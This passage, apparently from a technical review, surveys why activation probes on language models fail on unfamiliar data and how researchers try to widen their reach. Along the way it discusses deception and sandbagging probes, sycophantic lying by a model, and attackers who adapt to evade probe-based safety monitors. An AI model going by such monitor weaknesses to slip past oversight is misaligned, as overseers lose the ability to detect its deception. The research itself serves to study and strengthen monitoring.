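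D² = (5 × 1² − 4 × 1 × (−2) + 2 × (−2)²)/6 = 21/6 = 3.5.

In two dimensions the usual cut-off is 5.99, because 95% of normally distributed points have a smaller D². The point (1, −2) is below the cut-off, so it counts as ordinary. But the (1, 2) probe gives it a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and classifies a true statement as false.

A density model, which estimates how common activations are in each part of the space, can make the same mistake. Suppose it correctly describes the training data as two round clouds centred on (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The nearest centre to (1, −2) is then (−1, −2), at a squared distance of 4, which is again below the cut-off, so the model scores this true statement as a fairly typical false one. The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models could serve as a more detailed density model, but whether low density predicts a probe's mistakes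 remains to be tested.

Distance is more useful for a batch of inputs than for a single one. When c = −t, about 29% of activations exceed the cut-off, compared with about 3% of the training activations, so checking 200 new inputs would reveal that the population had changed. It wouldn't show whether the change affected the probe's accuracy, because D² doesn't depend on w. The same share of activations would exceed the cut-off for a probe with direction (1, 0), which stays 84.1% accurate.

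*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single direction w with a probability distribution over many linear probes. Each labelled example narrows the distribution, mostly for activations similar to it. For a new activation, the average of the probes' predictions gives a probability, and their spread indicates how much uncertainty remains given the labelled examples.

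The method can then distinguish doubt about whether a concept applies from doubt about the estimate itself. It gave a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit, with high confidence, which is close to the roughly 60% of people who say yes. It gave a 91% probability, with very little confidence, that an olive on a tree is a "blicket", a made-up concept illustrated by an olive in a martini glass. An ordinary probe would give only the two percentages.

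Wang and colleagues also used the spread to detect unfamiliar inputs to image models. They compared it with Mahalanobis distance, distance to the nearest training examples, and disagreement among 100 linear probes trained on resampled data. Their method did about as well as the best alternative on each task. Mahalanobis distance did worse, possibly because one can't estimate a full covariance matrix from fewer examples than there are dimensions.

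The unfamiliar inputs in these tests were images of random noise, which are much easier to detect than a sentence with an added "not". For subtler shifts, this kind of uncertainty has the same weakness as distance. In a simple Bayesian linear regression with unit noise and n training examples, the variance of the predicted score is about (1 + D²)/n. With 1,000 examples, this variance is 0.0045 at (1, −2), only 1.5 times its average over the training data. More training data of the same kind would reduce the variance there but would not correct the probe's error.

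Another approach is to look in the network for signs that it will generalize poorly, before any new data arrive. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) trained image classifiers on one dataset and found that some geometric measures of their activations on it predicted poor performance on a dataset with different classes, while ordinary test accuracy was a weak predictor. But the study measured performance by training a new linear probe on the second dataset, so it tested whether the network's features were reusable, not whether an old probe would still work.

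Comparing two probes trained on different data is an easy check that does depend on w. When two probes disagree about a true-or-false label, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates on any set of inputs add up to at least their rate of disagreement. The (1, 2) and (1, 0) probes disagree on about 16% of inputs where c = t and 76% where c = −t. At least one of them is therefore wrong on at least 38% of inputs where c = −t, and finding this bound requires no labels. Agreement is less informative, since both probes could rely on the same correlate.

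No test that uses only activations can rule out every failure, because the right label for an activation can depend on the population it comes from, as it does for the point (0, 2).

### Interventions

Changing an activation along w tests whether the model uses that direction, not just whether a probe can read it. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised birth-year probe fitted the years well but failed this kind of test.

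But researchers also have to choose the inputs for an intervention. In the steering test by Ying and colleagues, the directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely but did not change the probability of the correct answer. The wrong answers came from other questions, so it is unclear whether these directions would also suppress the mistakes the model makes on its own.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the result of an intervention carries over to new inputs. They trained small two-layer language models on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, which it does by comparing vectors called keys and queries. They replaced these vectors with simplified versions that kept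 only the few directions in which they varied most across a sample of training sequences, then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

The simplified model, with four directions, made the same predictions as the original almost every time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, a simplified model with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

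Another simplification, which doesn't depend on any data, had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the best-matching bracket. The altered model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. So an explanation that holds under one kind of shift may still fail under another.

The problem also appeared, less consistently, in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. For models trained on Java, the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java code. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component involved in this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

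A probe may fail on unfamiliar cases partly because its training sample lacks them, in which case adding some would help. But a feature can also matter to a model while contributing little to the variation in the model's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two directions of greatest variation kept, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it performed at chance on the hard one until at least four directions were kept.

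The same could happen to a probe if a researcher discards the directions of low variation before fitting it. In Ying and colleagues' data, true and false statements are thoroughly mixed along the directions of greatest variation, so most of the information about truth is in directions of lower variation.

Friedman and colleagues point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Early researchers studied the retina using simple bars and grids. Researchers who later used natural scenes found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. No experiment with bars and grids could have revealed these cells.

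One can test whether an intervention has the same effect on the inputs one cares about by repeating it on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this with Gemma and found that the effect of steering reversed after the conversation about chakras.

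## What widens the region in which a probe holds?

Training a probe on more varied data has the most evidence as a way to widen the region in which it holds. Researchers have also changed the training objective, the features that the probe reads and the shape of its boundary, and some have tried methods that need no labels. These changes often help only on data like the training data, or require someone to know in advance which correlated feature to guard against.

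### Many datasets instead of one

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 41 of the datasets and tested them on the other eight, which came from three tasks absent from the training data: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) in Llama 2 7B Chat. For comparison, they also trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a popular dataset for measuring truthfulness. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets.

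| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the tested task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus examples from the tested dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA was right 82.3% of the time on TruthfulQA itself. Training on the 41 datasets closed about 60% of the gap between that probe's accuracy on the test datasets and the 79.1% in the last row. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 64.8%, about five points less than the broadly trained probes.

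The number of examples hardly mattered. Ten per dataset worked about as well as 800, and the two-coordinate example suggests why. Let c = t in some datasets and c = −t in others, and let a be the average of ct over all the datasets. The covariance-corrected direction is then proportional to

(1, 2a/(5 − 4a²)).

With one dataset, a is 1 or −1. If each of K datasets is equally likely to have either sign, a is typically about 1/√K in size. If a is positive and of this size, accuracy where c = −t rises from 9.0% with one dataset to 68.6% with four, 78.4% with 16 and 80.8% with 41. A probe that ignores c reaches 84.1%. Adding examples to the existing datasets doesn't help, because it leaves a unchanged.

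This calculation assumes that the correlate changes sign between datasets. If its sign is the same in all of them, a stays at 1 however many datasets there are. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write wrong answers for most of the datasets that lacked them, so traces of its style could mark false answers in both the training and the test data. Such traces can't explain the whole gain, because the logistic probe also averaged 66% on the three sentence-completion datasets, which are multiple-choice and come with wrong answers.

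Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to judge answers, using the same training data, and applied the old logistic probe without refitting it. The probe's accuracy on the test datasets rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. This may be useful for catching errors, but the result applies to the fine-tuned model and doesn't help explain the original one.

A probe's training data has to vary in the same ways that new data will differ from it. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes trained on text in varied styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. But a new style is a fairly mild change. The deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* were trained on pairs that differed only in the system prompt. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a new test set built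 in the same way. On role-playing conversations, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ, the best probe scored only 0.706. The paper suggests that this difference in construction could explain the lower score, but so could model size, since a similar probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on role-playing.

### How many examples of each kind?

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how far examples of one kind of conversation can replace examples of another in a probe's training data. It covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept has four to six kinds of test conversation. For high-stakes situations, these include clinical documents and doctor–patient dialogues. For instruction-following,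 each kind shows one way to fail, such as refusing a harmless question or repeating the answer to an earlier one.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 of them, mainly using Gemma-3-27B-IT, and fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number of examples n grew:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ).

Here L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. At n = m the denominator is 2, so m is the number of examples needed for half of the total gain. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

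To find out why, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind of test conversation on three sets: examples of that kind only, the full mixture, and the mixture without that kind. With examples of the right kind only, half the gain took a median of 7 to 11 generated examples for every concept. The concepts differed in how much the other kinds helped, which the study measures in three ways:

- *R* is m for the full mixture divided by m for the right kind alone. It is 1 if any kind can replace any other, and equals the number of kinds if none can.
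- *G* is the gain from the mixture without the right kind, as a share of the gain from the full mixture.
- *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

The table gives medians, first for generated conversations and then for real ones.

| Concept | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 1.2 / 1.5 | 95% / 95% | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 2.1 / 2.5 | 90% / 76% | 0.86 / 0.75 |
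| Following instructions | 5.3 / 4.7 | 67% / 51% | 0.80 / 0.59 |

A probe for high-stakes situations can learn almost everything it needs about clinical documents from other conversations, but a probe for instruction-following learns much less about one kind of failure from examples of other kinds, so it has to be trained on examples of every kind.

T is the easiest of the three to measure, because it requires only a training set sorted into kinds. Checkervarty proposes estimating R from it with a straight line,

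R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is now the number of kinds. The estimate is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is at chance. For real instruction-following conversations, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. On real data, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds, and on generated data for 8 of 13.

The directions for different kinds (each the difference between the class averages) were about equally far from parallel for all three concepts. Yet for high-stakes situations, using one kind's direction to classify generated examples of another gave an AUROC of 0.95. A direction can therefore transfer well between kinds whose directions are nearly perpendicular, as the comparison of plain and covariance-weighted cosines also indicated.

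Adding training data of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction-following examples from a general description of the concept, the probe's average AUROC rose to 0.778 at 80 examples and then fell to 0.712 at 590. The average reached 0.879 when the prompts described each kind of test conversation. But Checkervarty wrote those descriptions knowing how the test sets had been built, and someone preparing for unknown traffic would have to guess. Even with generated examples of the right kind, probes levelled off at a median of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for real examples.

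This is one author's study of three concepts, and the uncertainty for a single kind can span a factor of ten. The general pattern is more reliable than the numbers because it appeared in both generated and real conversations.

### Text that the model wrote itself

Many of these training sets consist of text that people or other models wrote. Such data are *off-policy*, while *on-policy* data are the probed model's own output. Off-policy data can introduce a property that correlates with the probe's label. For example, if another model wrote the false answers, the probed model may assign them lower probability than the true ones, and the probe can then detect unlikely text instead of falsehood.

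Kirch and colleagues studied how off-policy training data affects probes in 2025. According to Checkervarty's summary, the effect of the method used to generate the data varies greatly between behaviours and is largest for those that depend on a reply's intent rather than its surface form. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap to a new domain may require much more diverse training data, so using on-policy examples does not remove the need for variety.

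On-policy examples of rare behaviour also take many attempts to collect. The model that Ying and colleagues tested for sycophantic lying switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. At that rate, collecting 1,000 lies takes nearly 12,000 attempts, and more if researchers discard unclear cases. Researchers can raise the rate by instructing the model to lie, but then the instruction correlates with lying in the training data.

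### Objectives that discount a correlate

A probe trained to minimise its average loss can neglect a small group of examples. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, instead chooses w and b to minimise

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, w·hᵢ + b),

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g and ℓ is the loss on one example, such as the logistic loss. The groups are usually combinations of the label and a known correlate.

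In the two-coordinate data, c = t in 90% of examples. Ordinary training gave a direction of (1, 0.66), which is much less accurate where c = −t than where c = t. Giving h₂ a positive weight lowers accuracy where c = −t, and giving it a negative weight lowers accuracy where c = t. Worst-group training therefore gives (1, 0), which is right 84.1% of the time in both groups. This lowers overall accuracy on data like the training data from 91.5% to 84.1%.

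In return, the method bounds the probe's average loss, apart from sampling error, on new data that contain the same groups in different proportions. The average loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The guarantee doesn't cover a new group, or a familiar group whose activations have changed.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Suppose the environments are two datasets, with c = t in 90% of the first and 70% of the second. The best weight on h₂, relative to h₁, is 0.66 in the first and 0.18 in the second, so h₂ fails the test. The best probe that uses only h₁ is the same in both, so it passes. But if c = t in 90% of both datasets, h₂ passes too, so this method also needs training data in which the correlation between c and t varies.

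*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (2023), a survey, lists applications of worst-group training to tasks such as machine translation and toxicity detection. Those applications train language systems for the task, so they don't establish that the objective helps a probe on fixed activations. It may not help, because a probe with 8,192 weights and a few hundred training examples can usually fit every group perfectly. All the group losses can then approach zero together, and minimising the largest one no longer favours one direction over another, so the direction depends mostly on the penalty on large weights. For probes, the case for these objectives therefore rests mainly on theory.

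### Sparse features and selected components

A probe might generalise better if it were trained on recognisable concepts instead of raw activations. One way to try this is with sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circles. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into dictionary directions, and the amount of each direction is called a latent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, selected the latents whose averages differed most between two classes and trained logistic probes on them.

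The comparison covered 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. When training and test data came from the same source, the sparse probes rarely beat the best ordinary probe. Eight tasks also had altered test data, for instance with the prompts translated or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. On these, the sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the probes were using irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank the latents by relevance, and keeping only the most relevant one raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the new data. The relevant latents themselves had failed to generalize to that data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and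 its AUROC on French prompts was only 0.64. A latent with a sensible description can therefore have a narrow region of validity.

Other tests provide little more evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise better than linear probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared the two methods on detecting whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. Ordinary probes did better within a dataset, and both methods varied widely in how well they transferred to other datasets.

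Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disputes what such experiments show about sparse autoencoders, arguing in a comment on the DeepMind team's post that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe whose only constraint is that it use few latents. In a fairer test, people would choose which latents the probe may use, based on their understanding of them.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses a similar test, but with principal components instead of latents and a language model as the judge. Principal components are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. For each of the first 100, a language model described the contrast between the examples at the two extremes and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. The study then trained a probe on role-playing conversations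 using only the 19 highest-rated components.

| Test set | All directions | 19 chosen components | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

This is a real out-of-distribution gain, because the judge was given only role-playing examples. The last column is an upper limit, because labelled test data was used to choose which components to exclude. It also shows that the role-playing data contained enough information to fit a much better probe once the misleading components were excluded. The result covers one model and one training set, and the gain was smaller on the test set that differed more from the training data.

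Sparse features can still help people notice a correlate and correct the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, yet responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. But they also found the same flaw by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

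### Curved boundaries

A curved boundary can separate some concepts that no flat boundary can. On the circle h = (cos θ, sin θ), suppose a concept holds when θ is between 0° and 90° or between 180° and 270°. No flat boundary separates these two arcs from the rest of the circle, but the sign of the product h₁h₂ does.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to a linear probe. Their score is

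s(h) = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 up to a chosen degree, and training sets the directions uₖᵣ and the weights λₖᵣ. The product h₁h₂ takes two terms of degree 2, because h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)². They fit the linear part first, freeze it, and then fit one degree at a time. At test time, the monitor can stop after the linear part if the score is already clear, and compute the higher terms only for doubtful inputs.

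Oldfield and colleagues trained these probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples and includes many prompts written to evade safety filters. For some models, the probes' accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompt was up to 10% higher than a linear probe's. The test examples came from the same dataset, so this gain was measured in distribution.

Extra flexibility can be a disadvantage outside the training data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's small neural network, for example, lost its lead to a linear regression on new corpora. A degree-2 term quadruples when an activation's distance along u doubles, so a term that was harmless in training can give an unusual activation an extreme score. A curved boundary can extend a probe's region where the training data trace the curve, but training data from a short arc of the circle give a probe of any degree no information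 about the rest.

### Doing without labels

If labelled examples teach a probe the wrong feature, one might try training it without labels. Contrast-consistent search does this, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA-30B. Its loss for a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ has two terms. The first is zero when the probabilities the probe assigns them add up to 1, and the second is the square of the smaller probability.

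The presence of a negation is only one of many features that can make both terms zero. Let f be any yes/no property that assigns 1 or 0 to each pair, and suppose the probe outputs p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f. The two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms are zero. With N pairs, all 2ᴺ possible assignments of f have a loss of zero.

A probe with limited weights can't reach all of these solutions equally well, and it tends to find the most prominent feature. Suppose that, after centring, x⁺ has the activation (t, 2c) and x⁻ has (−t, −2c). Here t is 1 if x⁺ is true and −1 if it is false, and c = ±1 could record whether someone quoted in the prompt agrees with x⁺. With p = σ(w·h), the two probabilities add up to 1, so only the second term of the loss matters. If w has length 3, the loss is σ(−3)² = 0.0022 when w points along the truth coordinate and σ(−6)² = 0.000006 when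 it points along the other. Training therefore favours the direction for the quoted person's opinion, because the network represents that opinion more strongly.

Farquhar and colleagues found this weakness in practice: contrast-consistent search picks up whichever feature is prominent in the data, which need not represent knowledge. The result therefore still depends on the data, because the choice of statements and surrounding text affects which feature is most prominent. A few labelled pairs would show whether the search had found truth, but this check requires labels again.

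### What a wider probe costs

A probe that works in more places may work less well in each. In the two-coordinate example, ignoring the correlate lowers accuracy wherever the correlate is reliable. This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since the joint truth probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did about as well in each domain as the best single probe. Mixing sources doesn't always help, either. When Checkervarty pooled the output of several generators, probes for high-stakes situations improved, probes for harmful replies stayed about the same, and probes for instruction-following got worse.

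Some kinds of data are also impractical to include. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources, so they mostly relied on changing how the probe combines its scores.

A probe's success on the kinds of data someone thought to add is weak evidence that it will work on other kinds. Lampinen and colleagues trained their stronger probe with "opposite day" prompts, and its readings still reversed in the conversation about chakras. A random sample of real traffic makes it possible to estimate how much a list of kinds leaves out. Suppose someone sorts 1,000 sampled conversations into kinds, and 30 of the kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, is that about 30/1,000, or 3%, of further conversations will belong to kinds missing from the sample.

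That estimate assumes that later conversations come from the same population as the sample. Attackers have a reason to make their conversations different. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

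## Can probes that each hold in one region be joined into a single explanation?

If several probes each hold in one region, we can look for a single explanation that covers all the regions, or keep the probes separate and add a rule for choosing between them. Paul Wang examines when a single explanation exists in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems* (2026). The paper is a draft and uses category theory, but readers need only a few definitions to follow its main results.

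### An explanation as a simpler system

Wang treats a network as a *system* with inputs, outputs and possibly internal states. Its dynamics determine the output and next state for each state and input. A *judge* translates the inputs and outputs into terms a person can interpret. For example, it might reduce a film review to the number of compliments in it, and reduce the network's reply to "positive" or "negative". An *explanation* is another system, usually a simpler one, that works entirely in the judge's terms. It comes with a map from the network's states to its own. Translating and then running the explanation must give the same result as running the network and then translating.

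Without internal states, the network is a function f, the explanation is a function g, and the condition is

g(j_I(x)) = j_O(f(x)) for every input x,

where j_I and j_O are the judge's translations of inputs and outputs. Wang counts a probe as an explanation of this kind. A linear probe fits if j_I(x) is the score that the input x produces and g checks whether that score is above zero. (The right-hand side describes the network's output, but the mathematics stays the same if one puts a label there, such as whether a statement is true.)

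A regional explanation has to meet the condition only for the states and inputs in its region.

### Separation and gluing

*Separation* holds if two explanations must agree overall whenever they agree on each of a set of regions that together cover every state and input. *Gluing* holds if explanations of those regions can always be combined into one explanation of the whole when they agree wherever the regions overlap. Mathematicians call a structure with both properties a sheaf. Whether explanations have these properties depends on what it means for two explanations to agree.

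| Two explanations agree if they | Separation | Gluing |
|---|---|---|
| are identical | Holds | Holds |
| share a common internal core | Can fail | Holds |
| make the same predictions | Holds | Can fail |
| make the same predictions on the region's own inputs | Holds if every region contains all the interpretable inputs | Can fail |

People who use probes mostly care about predictions, and separation holds for predictions. If two explanations make different predictions from some state, that state lies in one of the regions, so they disagree in that region too. Two probes that make the same predictions throughout every region are therefore interchangeable. But the regions have to cover every state, which a collection of test datasets never does.

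The last row has an exception because a region may lack some inputs. In Wang's example, a system accepts the inputs a and b, but one region contains only a and the other only b. Two explanations can then agree on every sequence made only of a's or only of b's, yet disagree on a followed by b.

### Four states that cannot be joined

Wang shows that gluing can fail for predictions with a system of four states.

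| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Outputs 0, stays in s₀ | Outputs 0, moves to s₂ |
| s₁ | Outputs 1, stays in s₁ | Outputs 1, stays in s₁ |
| s₂ | Outputs 1, moves to s₁ | Outputs 1, moves to s₁ |
| s₃ | Outputs 1, stays in s₃ | Outputs 1, moves to s₂ |

The judge gives a and b the same translation and leaves the outputs unchanged. One region contains s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the other contains s₁, s₂ and s₃.

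In the region with s₃, every output is 1, so an explanation with a single state that always outputs 1 is enough. In the region with s₀, the explanation has two states, one that outputs 0 forever and one that outputs 1 forever. It maps s₀ to the 0 state, and s₁ and s₂ to the 1 state. The two explanations agree on the overlap because both predict 1 forever from s₁ and s₂.

A joint explanation would have to predict 0 forever from s₀ and 1 forever from s₃. It can't distinguish a from b, so each of its states has only one successor. Input b takes the network from both s₀ and s₃ to s₂, so the explanation has to reach the same next state in both cases. To continue both predictions, that state would have to output both 0 forever and 1 forever, which is impossible.

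Comparing the explanations on the overlap did not reveal this conflict because Wang's definition lets an explanation translate a state one way at the start of a step and another way at the end. In the region with s₀, the state s₂ translates to "1 forever" at the start of a step, but to "0 forever" at the end of a step from s₀. So the regional explanation is right about single steps but not about longer runs. For example, if the network starts in s₀ and receives b twice, it outputs 0 and then 1, but the explanation predicts 0 both times. If each state could have only one translation, this region would have no exact explanation to join with any other.

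The example therefore depends heavily on the definition. Wang (2026) calls the results "finicky" and warns that changing the definitions changes them (*Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems*, conference slides).

### Gluing for probes

A probe has no internal state, so this conflict can't arise. Gluing can still fail if the judge gives the same translation to inputs in separate regions. In an early layer of a language model, for example, true statements may score high when they are affirmative and low when they are negated. Suppose the judge keeps only a score x between 0 and 1, and the correct output is x for affirmative statements and 1 − x for negated ones. Each region then has an exact explanation, and the regions don't overlap, so there is no input on which the two explanations could disagree. But at x = 0.9, a single function of x would have to output both 0.9 and 0.1.

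Wang proves that this can't happen if the inputs that share a translation always form one connected piece. The proof covers exact, continuous explanations without internal states, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. In the example, the inputs with x = 0.9 form two pieces, one affirmative and one negated. A judge that also kept the polarity of the statement would separate the two pieces. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from two truth directions works in much the same way.

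### How many regions must one check together?

Real probes are rarely exact, so Wang also considers explanations whose output is within ε of the correct output for every input. With this tolerance, checking regions two at a time may not be enough to tell whether their probes can be joined into a single explanation.

Suppose the output is a point in a plane, and three regions each contain one input. The judge gives all three inputs the same translation, so a joint explanation has to give them the same output. Let the correct outputs be (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3), the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. The midpoint between any two corners is at distance 1 from both. The best single output for all three is the centre of the triangle, which is 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each corner. If ε is 1.1, any two of the regions have a joint explanation, but the three together have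 none.

The number of regions one has to check together depends on the dimension of the output. For each region, the outputs within ε of all its correct values form a convex set, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A joint explanation needs an output that lies in all of these sets. By a theorem that Eduard Helly published in 1923, a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of the sets have one. In one dimension the sets are intervals. If every two intervals overlap, none starts after another has ended, so the latest starting point lies in all of them.

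| Output | Regions to check together |
|---|---|
| One of k hard labels | 2 |
| Probabilities for k classes | k |
| d numbers | d + 1 |

Probabilities for k classes add up to 1, so they have only k − 1 free dimensions, and it is enough to check that every group of k regions has a joint explanation. A hard label is either right or wrong, so two regions have a joint explanation only if they require the same label for each interpretable input. For hard labels, it is therefore enough to check every pair of regions.

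These numbers matter when someone compares explanations a few at a time. A person with all the correct outputs can instead look directly for the smallest ball that contains them.

The tolerance also applies to the worst error on any input, whereas most probing studies measure average performance. A truth probe that is right about 99% of statements still makes the largest possible error on the other 1%, so it doesn't count as an approximate explanation in Wang's sense. The theory is untested on real models. In the seminar talk, Wang lists experiments on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, as an open question.

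### Requiring a linear probe

Wang's count of two regions for hard labels assumes that the joint explanation can be any function of the interpretable input. Wang notes that this function may not even be continuous. If the judge passed on every activation unchanged and no two inputs had the same activation, a joint explanation would always exist, but it might be irregular and would be of little help to someone who wants a single linear probe.

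Checking regions two at a time can't establish that one linear probe works for all of them. Suppose each activation is a single number and three regions contain one example each: a negative at −1, a positive at 0 and another negative at 1. For any two of these examples, some probe w·h + b classifies both correctly, but no linear probe classifies all three correctly, because the positive example lies between the negative ones.

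Helly's theorem also gives the number of regions that have to be checked together here. For each region, the probes that give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1 form a convex set, because averaging two of them gives another. With D numbers in each activation, a probe has D weights and a threshold, so a single probe works in all the regions if every group of D + 2 regions has a probe that works in that group. The group size is 3 in the example and 8,194 for activations with 8,192 dimensions. With fewer regions than that, checking smaller groups can't guarantee that a joint probe exists, so one might as well try to train one on all the regions. Ying and colleagues trained a joint truth probe that worked across many domains.

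### Choosing a probe by region

If no single probe fits, one can keep the regional probes and add a *gate*, a rule that decides which probe to use for each input. In the two-coordinate example, the (1, 2) probe is 98.7% accurate where c = t and the (1, −2) probe is 98.7% accurate where c = −t, but each is only 9.0% accurate in the other population. Someone who knows which population each input comes from can use the right probe every time. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, whatever the activation, the combined accuracy is

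0.9 × 98.7% + 0.1 × 9.0% = 89.7%.

That is still better than the 84.1% of the (1, 0) probe, but below about 84% correct choices the single probe is better.

If the two populations are equally common, h₂ gives no information about t unless one also knows how c relates to t. A gate that reads only the activation therefore cannot improve on 84.1%, and neither can any other rule based on the activation alone.

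Such a gate can help when the regions lie apart in activation space. In the earlier example, truth shifts activations in the same way in regions A and B, but the variances differ. The best shared direction, (1, 1), is 81.4% accurate in each region, even with a separate threshold for each. The regional probes are 86.8% accurate, so a gate that always selected the right probe would raise accuracy by 5.4 points. The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues fitted could provide this gate without concept labels.

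Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested a gate that combines two probes for detecting wrong answers to factual questions. They first trained an ordinary probe, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to later tokens. The probe's prediction flipped for some answers, which suggests that it had relied on the link between question and answer, and stayed the same for the rest. They then trained a specialised probe on each group, and a third probe to predict which group an answer belongs to from the unaltered activation. The third probe is the gate, and its output p weights the two specialised probes by p and 1 − p. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

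| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| Two specialised probes, random gate | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.799 | 0.666 |
| Two specialised probes, trained gate | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |

The specialised probes with a trained gate beat the single probe by 3 to 4 points on each dataset. With a random gate, they did up to 13 points worse than the single probe, so each specialised probe is worth using only on its own group. The trained gate predicted the group imperfectly, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88. Some of the gain may come from the gate alone, because answers in the group that depends on the question are correct more often, so knowing the group helps predict whether an answer is correct.

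Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, use 64 groups for the same purpose. Training places a reference point for each group, and an input belongs to the groups in proportion to how closely its vector aligns with their reference points. Each group has its own linear score s_g. With π_g as the input's share in group g, the final score is

s = log Σ_g π_g exp(s_g).

Across four datasets, FLaG averaged an AUROC of 0.763 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.713 for a linear probe. Unlike the linear probe, FLaG also uses averages over the prompt and the answer, and statistics about how probable the answer's tokens were. With those inputs but only one group, the average was 0.726, so using multiple groups accounts for about 3.6 of the 5 points.

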